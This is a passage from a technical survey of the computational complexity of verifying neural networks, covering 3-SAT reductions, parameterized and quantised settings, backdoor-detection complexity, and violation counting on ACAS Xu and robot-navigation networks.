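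*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) gave every variable its own bool output and required each to be 0. The later version adds these outputs into one but still allows every real number as an input. The outputs for two inputs that are neither 0 nor 1 can then cancel out, since bool(0.5) = −0.5 and bool(1.5) = 0.5. Limiting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 fixes this, because no bool output is positive there and the sum is 0 only if every output is 0.

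Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on any region that contains an open set, that is, includes a small ball around some point. The region could be round, so the difficulty doesn't depend on corners. The reduction from 3-SAT does use them: a cube with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, and each is a candidate for a violation. Their proof starts from the question of whether a network's output can take every real value, and shows that this is the reverse of a basic verification task. They conclude that the difficulty is a property of the ReLU layer itself.

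### Three weight values

The constructions above use a few specific numbers, such as −1, 0, ½ and 1. Sälzer and Lange proved that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, verification is also NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}. Their result addresses the objection that real networks are unlikely to contain the exact combination of numbers used in the constructions.

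This is a separate construction with eight layers, two inputs for each variable and 2n + 1 outputs. It doesn't show that verification is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and only three weight values.

The main change is that true and false are no longer 1 and 0. The gadget that tests an input is now

disc(x) = d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx).

The gadget's output is d + c²x for negative x, which is 0 only at x = −d/c², and d − cdx for positive x, which is 0 only at x = 1/c. At x = 0 the output is d. Requiring the output to be 0 therefore leaves two possible inputs, and the construction uses 1/c for true and −d/c² for false. With c = ½ and d = 3, for example, true is 2 and false is −12. With c = d = 1, the gadget computes 1 − |x|, so true is 1 and false is −1.

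The second input for each variable, x̄, supplies the negated literals. The property requires another output, −cx − cx̄, to be 0, which forces x̄ to equal −x. Further gadgets convert both inputs to a common scale where every true literal is −dc and every false literal is 0.

The "or" gadget then has to produce one value for all true clauses and another for false ones. For c ≥ 1 the 2021 paper uses

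dc⁴ − c·ReLU(dc² + c²(u + v + w)),

where u, v and w are the converted literals. If all three are false, this equals dc⁴ − dc³. If at least one is true, their sum is at most −dc, so the expression inside the ReLU is at most dc² − dc³. This is never positive when c ≥ 1, so the ReLU is 0 and the output is dc⁴. When c is less than 1, dc⁴ takes the place of dc² inside the ReLU, and the same argument works. Numbers like dc⁴ aren't among the allowed values, but the network can produce them by starting with a bias of d and multiplying by −c four times in successive layers. A final unit adds up the m clauses with weight d, and the total must equal m·d²c⁴.

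The theorem allows identity units alongside the ReLUs. Replacing each identity unit with a pair of ReLUs requires the opposite of each weight, but c and −d are in the set only if c = d. In that case the set is −c, 0 and c, so three values are enough even for networks that use only ReLUs.

Sälzer and Lange also show how to do without the 0 when c = d, provided the region may relate inputs to each other. A weight of 0 lets a unit ignore an input. If the region requires x̄ = −x, a unit can instead give both inputs the weight c, so that their contributions cancel. Verification is therefore NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases are all −c or c.

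These results show that restricting a network's weights to a few values is not enough on its own to make verification easy. The theorem depends on being able to arrange those values to encode an arbitrary formula, so it doesn't imply that a network is hard to verify just because it contains a negative weight, a zero and a positive weight, as nearly every network with some missing connections does.

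### Constructed networks and trained ones

The reduction sets every weight directly from the formula, without any training, and the resulting network is useful only for deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses gives a single hidden layer of 6,000 units. That layer has six million weights, but nearly all of them are 0, because each variable unit depends on one input and each clause unit on three. There is no reason to expect a network trained on sensor readings or images to have this structure, and the proof doesn't show how often training produces networks that are equally hard to verify.

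Researchers can still use such networks to test verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* adapts the gadgets to turn logical formulas into benchmark problems.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that, apart from trivial cases, a practically relevant class of networks with polynomial-time verification is unlikely to exist. Their theorems support this for classes defined by depth, number of outputs or choice of weight values, since verification is already hard at or near the smallest possible setting of each. The conclusion is less secure for classes defined by how the networks were produced, because nobody has described the networks that training produces precisely enough to prove a theorem about them.

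The reduction also needs a separate input for each variable. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and a five-input network can encode only formulas with at most five variables this way. Such a formula has at most 32 assignments, which a computer can check immediately.

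## How the difficulty changes with the network, the arithmetic and the property

The networks that encode 3-SAT need another input for each variable added to the formula. In practice, the sensors usually fix the number of inputs, and engineers add units and layers instead. Whether verification stays hard depends on which quantities can grow, and results that seem to contradict each other usually hold different quantities fixed. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so limiting the depth alone doesn't remove the difficulty.

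### Few inputs

Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLU units. Each unit switches between on and off where its weighted sum is 0. With two inputs these points form a straight line, and with d inputs they form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in d dimensions. The n hyperplanes cut the input space into pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. The number of pieces is at most

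1 + n + C(n, 2) + ... + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. For fixed d this grows like nᵈ. With two inputs and 100 units there are at most 5,051 pieces but 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns, so nearly all the patterns are empty. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses a known method to list the pieces without going through the empty patterns, then solves a linear program on each piece for each output inequality. If the number of inputs is fixed, this takes polynomial time.

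Deeper networks need more rounds of cutting. Within one piece the first hidden layer is linear, so the units of the second hidden layer again switch along hyperplanes and cut the piece into at most about nᵈ smaller ones. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this method verifies a network with ℓ layers in n^((ℓ−1)d) time, multiplied by a polynomial in the problem size. Here ℓ includes the output layer, so ℓ − 1 is the number of hidden layers. In an ACAS Xu network, the 50 units of one hidden layer cut the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Six rounds give at most 1.8 × 10³⁸ pieces, which is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns but still too many to list.

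This running time grows quickly because d is the exponent of n. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, nᵈ is 10³⁰, while an algorithm that took 2ᵈn³ steps would need only about 10¹². A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm has a running time like the second, in which the parameter affects a constant factor but not the power of n. Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLU units, since k units give at most 2ᵏ linear programs. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[ℓ−1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that most specialists believe are not fixed-parameter tractable, and each class includes the one before it.

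Their proof for one hidden layer starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Each node gets a whole number as its label, and the network has one input per colour, which selects a node by equalling its label. The output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1, each made from three ReLU units like the spike network. One set of spikes adds 1 for each input that equals a label. Another adds 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of two joined nodes' labels. The labels come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. If the nodes labelled 2 and 8 are joined, there is a spike at 10, and no other pair of labels adds up to 10. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if the three nodes exist and never exceeds 5 otherwise. The number of inputs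 depends only on k, not on the size of the graph, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would also find such groups of nodes quickly in huge graphs.

Froese and colleagues also show that, if the exponential-time hypothesis holds, no algorithm for a fixed number of layers can have an exponent that grows more slowly than d, so the exponent in the enumeration method is essentially the best possible. According to Fortnow's account, OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT refutes the hypothesis, which leaves this lower bound unproved. The algorithm doesn't automatically give a faster way to verify networks, however. The W[ℓ−1]-hardness still stands because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

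### One input and unlimited depth

Enumeration takes polynomial time only if both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. With one input and L hidden layers of n units, the line can break into as many as (n + 1)ᴸ intervals, which is exponential in L. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with one input if the depth can grow.

The encoded problem is whether a formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment in which exactly k variables are true. The input represents the whole assignment as one k-digit number in base n, and each digit is the index of a variable to set to true. For n = 10 and k = 3, the input 472 sets variables 4, 7 and 2 to true.

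The network extracts one digit per hidden layer. For each of 100, 200, ..., 900, the first layer contains a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 just before that number. When the input is 472, four of the ramps have reached 1 and the rest are still 0, so their sum is the leading digit, 4. The network subtracts 400 and passes on 72, and the next layer does the same with 10, 20, ..., 90. The remaining layers evaluate the formula. Some real inputs fall on a ramp and produce faulty digits, but these cannot create a false violation, because the layers that evaluate the formula can give a positive output only if a suitable assignment exists, whatever numbers they receive.

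This result removes an apparent limit of the 3-SAT reduction, which can encode only a five-variable formula in a network with five inputs. A deeper network can encode much larger formulas in the same five inputs. The result still doesn't show that the ACAS Xu networks are hard to verify, since their depth is fixed at six hidden layers.

### Very narrow networks

The digit-extracting network has one input but wide layers, with about two units for each possible value of a digit. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues study one-input networks whose layers are also narrow. With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time, because the network computes a function that only rises or only falls and each layer adds at most one bend. They prove that verification is NP-complete with four units per layer, one input between 0 and 1, and unlimited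 depth. The cases of two and three units per layer are still open for this input range.

A narrow network can hold only a few numbers at a time, so here too a single number has to encode the whole assignment. Bournez and colleagues write that number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment (true, false, true) becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. Numbers that start with 1 lie below ½ and numbers that start with 3 lie at or above ¾, so the network can compute the first digit with a function that changes gradually between ½ and ¾. Binary doesn't work because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can't compute a function with a jump.

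But most inputs between 0 and 1 are not valid codes. If a verifier could assume that the input was one of the 2ⁿ codes for n variables, a width of 3 would be enough for NP-completeness. To cover all real inputs, the construction adds a test that uses two units per layer. It stretches and folds the interval n times so that the result is 0 only very close to a valid code. The test must be extremely sensitive because the layers that evaluate the clauses can magnify a small error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of variables times the number of clauses. The fourth unit carries the test's result to the end of the network.

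These results are compatible with the polynomial-time algorithm for networks with few ReLU units. The 3-SAT reduction uses one wide layer and the October construction uses many layers of four units, but in both the total number of ReLU units grows with the formula. Limiting only the width, the depth or the number of inputs does not prevent that growth.

### The same network applied repeatedly

A controller works in a loop, where its output changes the situation it has to respond to next. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, model such a loop as a ReLU network of width 4 whose four outputs become its next four inputs. They ask whether some starting point in a given region ever leads to a state in a forbidden region. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

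- If the input to the problem spells out the limit in unary, with one mark per step, the question is NP-complete.
- If the limit is a binary number, the question is NEXP-complete. Thirty binary digits can stand for a billion steps, so the loop can run for exponentially longer than the problem takes to write down.
- With no limit, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case.

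NEXP is defined like NP, but allows exponential instead of polynomial checking time. Its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

The proof has the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, again in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3. A second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third is working space. The fourth starts at 0 and becomes permanently positive if the machine reads an invalid digit. The forbidden region requires it to be 0, so invalid starting points can't produce a false violation. The network can't correct these points, because any continuous function that maps every point of a convex region to a valid code must be constant.

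Undecidability therefore concerns loops that may run forever. Verifying a single pass through a width-4 network, or a number of passes written in unary, is still NP-complete. Real control loops also contain a vehicle or other physical system, and the theorem covers that system only if the network represents it too.

### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks so far have carefully chosen weights. The simplex method for linear programming is also slow on specially constructed problems, but it is fast on average after random changes to their numbers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether a little noise makes verification easy in the same way. An opponent chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise. The noisy values are limited to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a fixed number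 of binary digits.

No sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and specialists generally believe that it does not contain NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs to each hidden unit, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

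The earlier reduction from 3-SAT isn't enough to prove this. Its outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by at least 1 however large the formula is, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore uses a network in which the difference grows too. For a clause whose literals have the values a, b and c, it computes

⅔[ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

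If a clause's literals are 0 or 1 and t of them are true, the bracketed part contributes t/3. For a true clause, the last term subtracts (t − 1)/3, which leaves ⅓. A false clause contributes 0. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so the largest output is a third of the most clauses any assignment can satisfy.

The gap comes from a 2001 theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the m clauses unsatisfied. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. On average, the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m. The probability that it changes the correct verdict is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses. A verifier that was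 fast on the noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT.

The theorem shows that hard instances don't depend on exact coincidences among the weights. But it doesn't imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify, because the opponent still chooses the network before the noise is added.

### Architectures that are easier to verify

Some architectures make the linear pieces easy to find. In a two-level lattice network, the output is the largest of several minimums of linear functions. The spike network, for example, can be rewritten as

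max(0, min(1000x − 500, 502 − 1000x)).

The three linear functions in this formula cross at x = 0.5, 0.501 and 0.502. Between crossings their order doesn't change, so the same function supplies the output. In general, N linear functions of d inputs cross on at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, and a verifier can list the pieces between them as it does for one hidden layer. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that this takes time polynomial in the size of the network when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs.

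Converting a deep network to this form can make it exponentially larger, which cancels the benefit of easier verification. A lattice network needs a separate entry for each distinct linear function in its output, and the number of these functions can grow exponentially with the size of the deep network.

In an additive network, inputs don't interact: each goes through its own small network, and the model adds the results and classifies by the sign of the total. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study in *Additive Models Explained* whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the classification whatever values the others take. This verification question takes polynomial time if each input has a short list of possible values, because the lowest possible total is the sum of the separate networks' lowest values, which a program can find one network at a time. For ordinary networks, the question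 remains hard even when every input is 0 or 1.

Bassan and colleagues show that the same question about additive networks is coNP-hard when the inputs are continuous. This fits the result for one input and unlimited depth, since each component of an additive network can be a one-input network of unlimited depth. Limiting the depth of the components would make the question easy again, because each component would have only polynomially many linear pieces.

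For other architectures, the difficulty depends on whether the property sets a lower or an upper limit on the output. If all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, the network computes a convex function, and a linear program can easily find its lowest output over a region defined by linear inequalities. The program can treat every ReLU like the clause units in the 3-SAT reduction, because minimising the output pushes each unit's variable down to the correct value. This makes it easy to check a property that requires the output to stay above a limit.

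Checking an upper limit on a network's output is hard even when the output is a convex function of the inputs. Soltanalian describes a network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, using the two units ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) for each edge. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the output reaches its maximum with every input at 0 or 1, because it is convex in each input. The maximum is therefore the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the graph's nodes are split in two, known as the maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute. For a triangle it is 2, which the network reaches at (0, 1, 0). The network also shows that verification stays hard with one hidden layer and at most two non-zero weights into each ReLU unit, a question Sälzer and Lange had left open in 2021.

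### Smooth activations in exact arithmetic

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid eˣ/(eˣ + 1) or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. These functions are not made of finitely many linear pieces, so guessing an activation pattern no longer reduces the problem to a linear program. Nobody knows whether a complete verifier for such networks can exist for exact arithmetic on real numbers.

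Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect this to a question that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about real numbers is true, if the statement uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons and logical words such as "and" and "for every". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists when statements can also use the exponential function, and the question remains open.

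An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks with sigmoid or tanh units. The sigmoid equation y = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, which uses only multiplication, addition and the exponential. Tanh units have a similar form.

The converse requires a way to recover multiplication and exponentials from activation functions. Isac and colleagues use sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation called NLReLU, which is ln(max(0, x) + 1). A verification question can ask for a number a whose sigmoid is x, so it can also use the inverse functions. For x between 0 and 1,

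sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because the terms ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. Logarithms then give multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b, and a restricted form of the exponential. Earlier work by Macintyre and Wilkie shows that deciding statements with this restricted form is enough to settle Tarski's problem.

So for networks that can use all of these activations, a complete verifier exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. The proof doesn't establish this equivalence for networks that use only sigmoids, and Isac and colleagues note that an algorithm is known for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

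### Smooth activations with a tolerance

The uncertainty disappears if the verifier may be slightly wrong near the limit. Bournez and colleagues use a tolerance δ > 0 in their November 2026 paper. The answer must be "yes" if some input gives an output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if no output comes within 2δ of it. Between these cases, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even with only six units per layer.

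The tolerance puts the problem in NP because a rounded input is now enough as evidence. A checker can compute the output to a limited number of digits and doesn't have to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal. With this tolerance, verifying smooth networks is therefore no harder than verifying ReLU networks in terms of complexity class.

### Fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits and round after each operation, so a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs the network. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) gives this as a reason to study rounded networks directly.

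For linear properties, rounding doesn't change the complexity class. Verifying a network already stored in its final format is still NP-complete. An input that violates the property can serve as the evidence, since it has a limited number of bits and a computer can check it by running the network. The 3-SAT reduction still works because it needs only numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, plus enough bits to add up the clauses.

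*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying rounded networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. It contains both NP and coNP, and most specialists believe it is larger. The proof relies on two further assumptions, so it does not by itself show that rounding makes networks harder to verify.

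Alsmann and colleagues allow properties in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. They also treat the number of bits as part of the problem and write it in binary. Seven decimal digits are enough to specify an arithmetic with a million bits per number, so one input can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, which makes it too long to serve as an NP certificate. They attribute the jump in complexity to the bit-vector properties, but their theorems show that both assumptions are needed. When the network is already stored in its final format, verifying bit-vector properties is still only NP-complete.

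When both assumptions apply, verification is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic. The algorithm reads all the inputs and outputs together, one bit position at a time, starting from the right. As in adding long numbers by hand, it needs to store only the carries, along with a guessed activation pattern and some information about rounding. This information fits in polynomial memory even if the numbers are too long to fit.

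Floating-point numbers add a difficulty because they have exponents. To add two of them, the computer first shifts one until their digits line up, and a large shift requires the algorithm to store too many bits. The problem is still PSPACE-complete if the number of exponent bits is fixed. Otherwise, Alsmann and colleagues prove only that it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP.

They also state that linear properties remain NP-complete when the number of bits is part of the problem. Their proof limits the length of a violation using a theorem about linear programs without rounding, so this result is less secure than the one for networks in their final format.

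### Backdoors and other properties with more quantifiers

An ordinary property has one quantifier, since it must hold for every input in a region. Other safety questions mix "some" and "every". Detecting a backdoor, for instance, means checking whether some hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer on every input.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a network has a backdoor, meaning some trigger that works on every input, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the trigger's values come from a finite list. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more switch between "some" and "every". Checking that a single proposed trigger works on every input is a coNP question that an existing verifier can handle. But a polynomial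 number of such checks can't replace the search over triggers unless the hierarchy collapses, which most specialists consider unlikely. Deciding whether the network has no backdoor is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ.

Restricting the trigger to a finite list of values matters because, in Wurm's network, an input of ½ makes a literal and its negation both count as false, which no assignment of truth values can do. Triggers with continuous values therefore pose a different problem.

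The general rule comes from a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. A ReLU network can be written as a formula that uses only addition, comparisons and multiplication by constants, and the formula's length is proportional to the network's size. Sontag's theorem places statements built from such formulas at the level of the hierarchy that matches their quantifiers. Some security properties do not move up a level. Monotonicity, which requires the output never to fall when a chosen input feature rises, compares two inputs but still has the form "for every pair of inputs". Checking it is coNP-complete, as is checking a common definition of fairness that compares a person with a counterfactual version of that person.

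The rule fails if the weights are unknown too. Faulty memory or analogue hardware can change a network's weights, so one may ask whether any weights within given ranges allow a violation. Each weight then multiplies a value that is also unknown, so the formula contains products of variables. Wurm proves that this question is ∃ℝ-complete. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification is a linear program.

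This doesn't conflict with Soltanalian's theorem about noise. In that theorem, random noise changes the weights before verification, and the verifier receives a network with known weights. In Wurm's problem, the verifier has to consider all the allowed weights at once.

### Approximating the worst output

Estimating a network's worst output is, in general, no easier than reaching an exact verdict. Froese and colleagues show that approximating the largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, even for networks with one input if the depth is unlimited. The maximum output of their networks is positive if the encoded problem has a solution and 0 or less if it doesn't. Even an estimate that was off by a factor of a million would have the right sign, which is enough to tell whether a solution exists.

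That argument relies on the maximum being close to 0 in one of the cases, but the network from Soltanalian's proof gives a hardness result without this condition. Before the noise, its largest output is either m/3 or at most 0.3m, so an estimate guaranteed to be within 5% of the true value would distinguish the two cases. Producing such an estimate for every network is therefore NP-hard.

Allowing a fixed additive error doesn't make the problem easier either. In the one-hidden-layer reduction from 3-SAT, the network's maximum output is either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, so estimating it with an error below ½ is NP-hard. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises that threshold to 500. Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for the smallest output of networks with four units per layer.

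Verifiers rely on fast methods for bounding a network's output. These methods can compute a correct upper bound in polynomial time, and a low enough bound proves the property. But unless P = NP, they can't guarantee that the bound is close to the true maximum for every network.

### The results side by side

The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a violation exists, except in the rows that name another question. "Fixed" means the quantity has the same limit for every network in the family.

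| Network or question | What is fixed | What can grow | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | number of ReLU units | inputs | polynomial |
| ReLU | one hidden layer | inputs, width | NP-complete |
| ReLU | inputs and depth | width | polynomial, with a large exponent |
| ReLU | one input | depth, width | NP-complete |
| ReLU | one unit per layer | depth | polynomial |
| ReLU, one input from 0 to 1 | two or three units per layer | depth | open |
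| ReLU, one input from 0 to 1 | four units per layer | depth | NP-complete |
| ReLU, applied repeatedly | four units per layer | number of steps | NP-complete (limit in unary), NEXP-complete (limit in binary), undecidable (no limit) |
| ReLU with random noise on the weights | one hidden layer, noise level | inputs, width | no polynomial expected time for every original network unless NP ⊆ BPP |
| Two-level lattice | inputs | number of linear functions | polynomial |
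| Convex ReLU, output must stay above a limit | direction of the property | inputs, width, depth | polynomial |
| Convex ReLU, output must stay below a limit | direction of the property | inputs, width, depth | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, exact arithmetic | – | inputs, width, depth | decidable exactly if Tarski's problem is |
| Common smooth activations, with a tolerance | six units per layer | depth | NP-complete |
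| Rounded arithmetic, linear or bit-vector property | final number format | inputs, width, depth | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point arithmetic, bit-vector property | – | number of bits, written in binary | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a backdoor trigger exist? | list of trigger values | inputs, width, depth | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can weights within given ranges allow a violation? | – | inputs, width, depth | ∃ℝ-complete |
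| Estimate the largest output within a constant factor | – | inputs, width, depth | NP-hard |

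## What a verdict leaves out when networks are compared

The hardness results concern one network at a time, but developers often have several to choose from. Training usually starts from random weights, so ten training runs on the same data give ten different networks. If a verifier returns "violated" for all ten, the developer knows only that each network breaks the rule on at least one input, and can't tell from this which is safest.

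Marzari and colleagues make this point in the paper that introduced the problem of counting violations. A "holds" verdict needs no further investigation, they argue, while "violated" leaves open how many violations there are and how likely the network is to run into one. Spelled out, the argument against ranking networks by verdict has three premises:

1. To rank networks by safety, one needs a measure that takes different values for networks that differ in safety.
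2. A verifier's verdict on a property, once it reaches one, is either "holds" or "violated".
3. The networks that a developer has to choose between often all get "violated".

If networks with the same verdict can differ greatly in safety, a developer often can't use the verdict to distinguish the networks they need to tell apart.

### Same verdict, different behaviour

They can, as two very small networks show. Each has one input x, one ReLU unit and one output:

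ReLU(x) − 0.001 and ReLU(x) − 0.9.

Two networks, ReLU(x) − 0.001 and ReLU(x) − 0.9, must each output at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. ReLU(x) equals x in this region, so the first network's output is negative only when x is below 0.001, while the second's is negative whenever x is below 0.9. Both get the verdict "violated", although the first fails on 0.1% of the region and the second on 90%.

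A verifier also returns the violation it found, but it may well return x = 0 for both networks, since that input violates the property in each. Running time doesn't help much either, because how soon a search finds a violation depends on where it starts and how it proceeds, as well as on how common violations are. When Marzari and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on branch and bound, on three ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2, it took between 8.1 and 8.2 seconds on each.

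The difference also appears in trained networks. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) reports exact violation rates for three ACAS Xu networks, computed by splitting the region of φ2 until each part was entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The two numbers in each network's name identify it within the set of 45.

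| Network | Verdict on φ2 | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| N4,9 | violated | 0.15% |
| N4,3 | violated | 1.43% |
| N5,8 | violated | 2.20% |

Violations are nearly 15 times as common in N5,8 as in N4,9. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, confirmed the order of the three networks with a different program, which computed guaranteed bounds that do not overlap.

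A measure can separate networks without measuring their safety. The size of the file that stores the weights, for example, would separate many networks. The argument shows that the verdict lacks something a ranking needs, but not that the violation rate is the right replacement.

### How often every candidate fails

The premise that candidates often all fail is empirical, and the evidence for it is thinner than for the other two. According to Marzari and colleagues, φ2 fails on 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. That count seems to be at least one too high, because α,β-CROWN returned "holds" for one of the 34, N3,3, in their own test. For another, N3,2, their estimate of the violation rate does not exclude 0. This leaves 32 clear violators among the 36 networks to which, according to Boetius and colleagues, φ2 applies. Those 36 networks form 630 pairs, and in 496 of them, nearly four-fifths,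 both networks violate the property, so the verdict alone can't rank one above the other.

But the complete system uses all of these networks, each in different situations, so N4,9 can't replace N5,8. The system's developers could use the rates to decide which network to retrain first.

Robot navigation gives a closer match, because a developer could swap one network for another. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli also measured three networks that steer a mobile robot towards a target without a map. Each has nine inputs (seven laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the target), two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, and three outputs, one for each action. The property covers a region of inputs where an obstacle is close ahead and there is free space on both sides, and it requires that the robot not drive forward. All three networks violate it, on 27.98%, 20.88% and 25.62% of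 the region. Choosing the best network over the worst would reduce the share of violations by a quarter.

Neither example shows how common such ties are in practice. The researchers picked the three ACAS Xu networks because φ2 fails on them, and three robot networks are a small sample. Whether networks tie also depends on how strict the property is, since every candidate will fail a strict enough property and pass a lenient enough one. In the example with one ReLU unit, if the developer required the output to be at least −0.5, ReLU(x) − 0.001 would pass and ReLU(x) − 0.9 would fail. This would break the tie only because the developer happened to choose a limit between the two networks' lowest outputs.

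### Where the verdict is enough

When the verdict is "holds", no input violates the property, so the violation rate is 0, even if some inputs are more likely than others. An estimate of the rate can be much less informative in this case. For N3,3, α,β-CROWN took 74 seconds to reach the verdict "holds" on φ2. The approximate counting method of Marzari and colleagues ran for 245 minutes on the same network and could only place the rate between 0% and 2.54%, with 99% confidence. That range also includes the rates of N4,9, N4,3 and N5,8.

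Two networks can both get the verdict "holds" even when one is much closer to failing. For example, ReLU(x) + 0.001 and ReLU(x) + 0.9 both keep the output above 0, but their lowest outputs are 0.001 and 0.9. Developers who care about this margin can make it part of the property. If they require an output of at least 0.1, only the second network passes.

The verdict is also the right test when no violation is tolerable. The third ACAS Xu property, φ3, forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, so a single violation could mean a collision. Someone who will accept only a network with no violations needs just the verdict, because learning that an unsafe network's violation rate is 0.15% would not make it acceptable.

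A low violation rate can also be misleading. In the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, the violations can be isolated points, so they fill 0% of the region even though the property fails. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of networks by trial and error to control agents. They found that violations could be concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing was unlikely to find them, and that even a few violations had a major effect on the system's safety.

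Yet the same researchers object to relying on the verdict alone, because "violated" does not show whether a network breaks the rule almost always or almost never. This objection is compatible with a strict standard. The standard settles which networks to reject, but developers who have rejected all of them may still want to know which is closest to passing, or whether the latest round of training helped. If training reduces the violation rate from 90% to 0.1%, the verdict is "violated" before and after.

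Not every property needs such a strict standard, either. An operator might reasonably tolerate the occasional unnecessary turn that a violation of φ2 can cause, and would then want to know how common such violations are.

### Choosing robot policies by verdict

Verdicts can also help select a network. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used them to choose the best available policy for a robot from a pool of candidates, where each policy was a trained network that determined the robot's next action from what it sensed. They ruled out policies that could lead to collisions or infinite loops. The loops are easy to miss in testing. One robot generally reached its target but could get stuck in an endless alternating loop, and it escaped when an extra obstacle changed its sensor readings.

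Amir and colleagues also used verification to identify overly cautious policies, so that users could choose ones that might find shorter paths. They report that their approach did better than gradient attacks, which look for violations by following the slope of the network's output.

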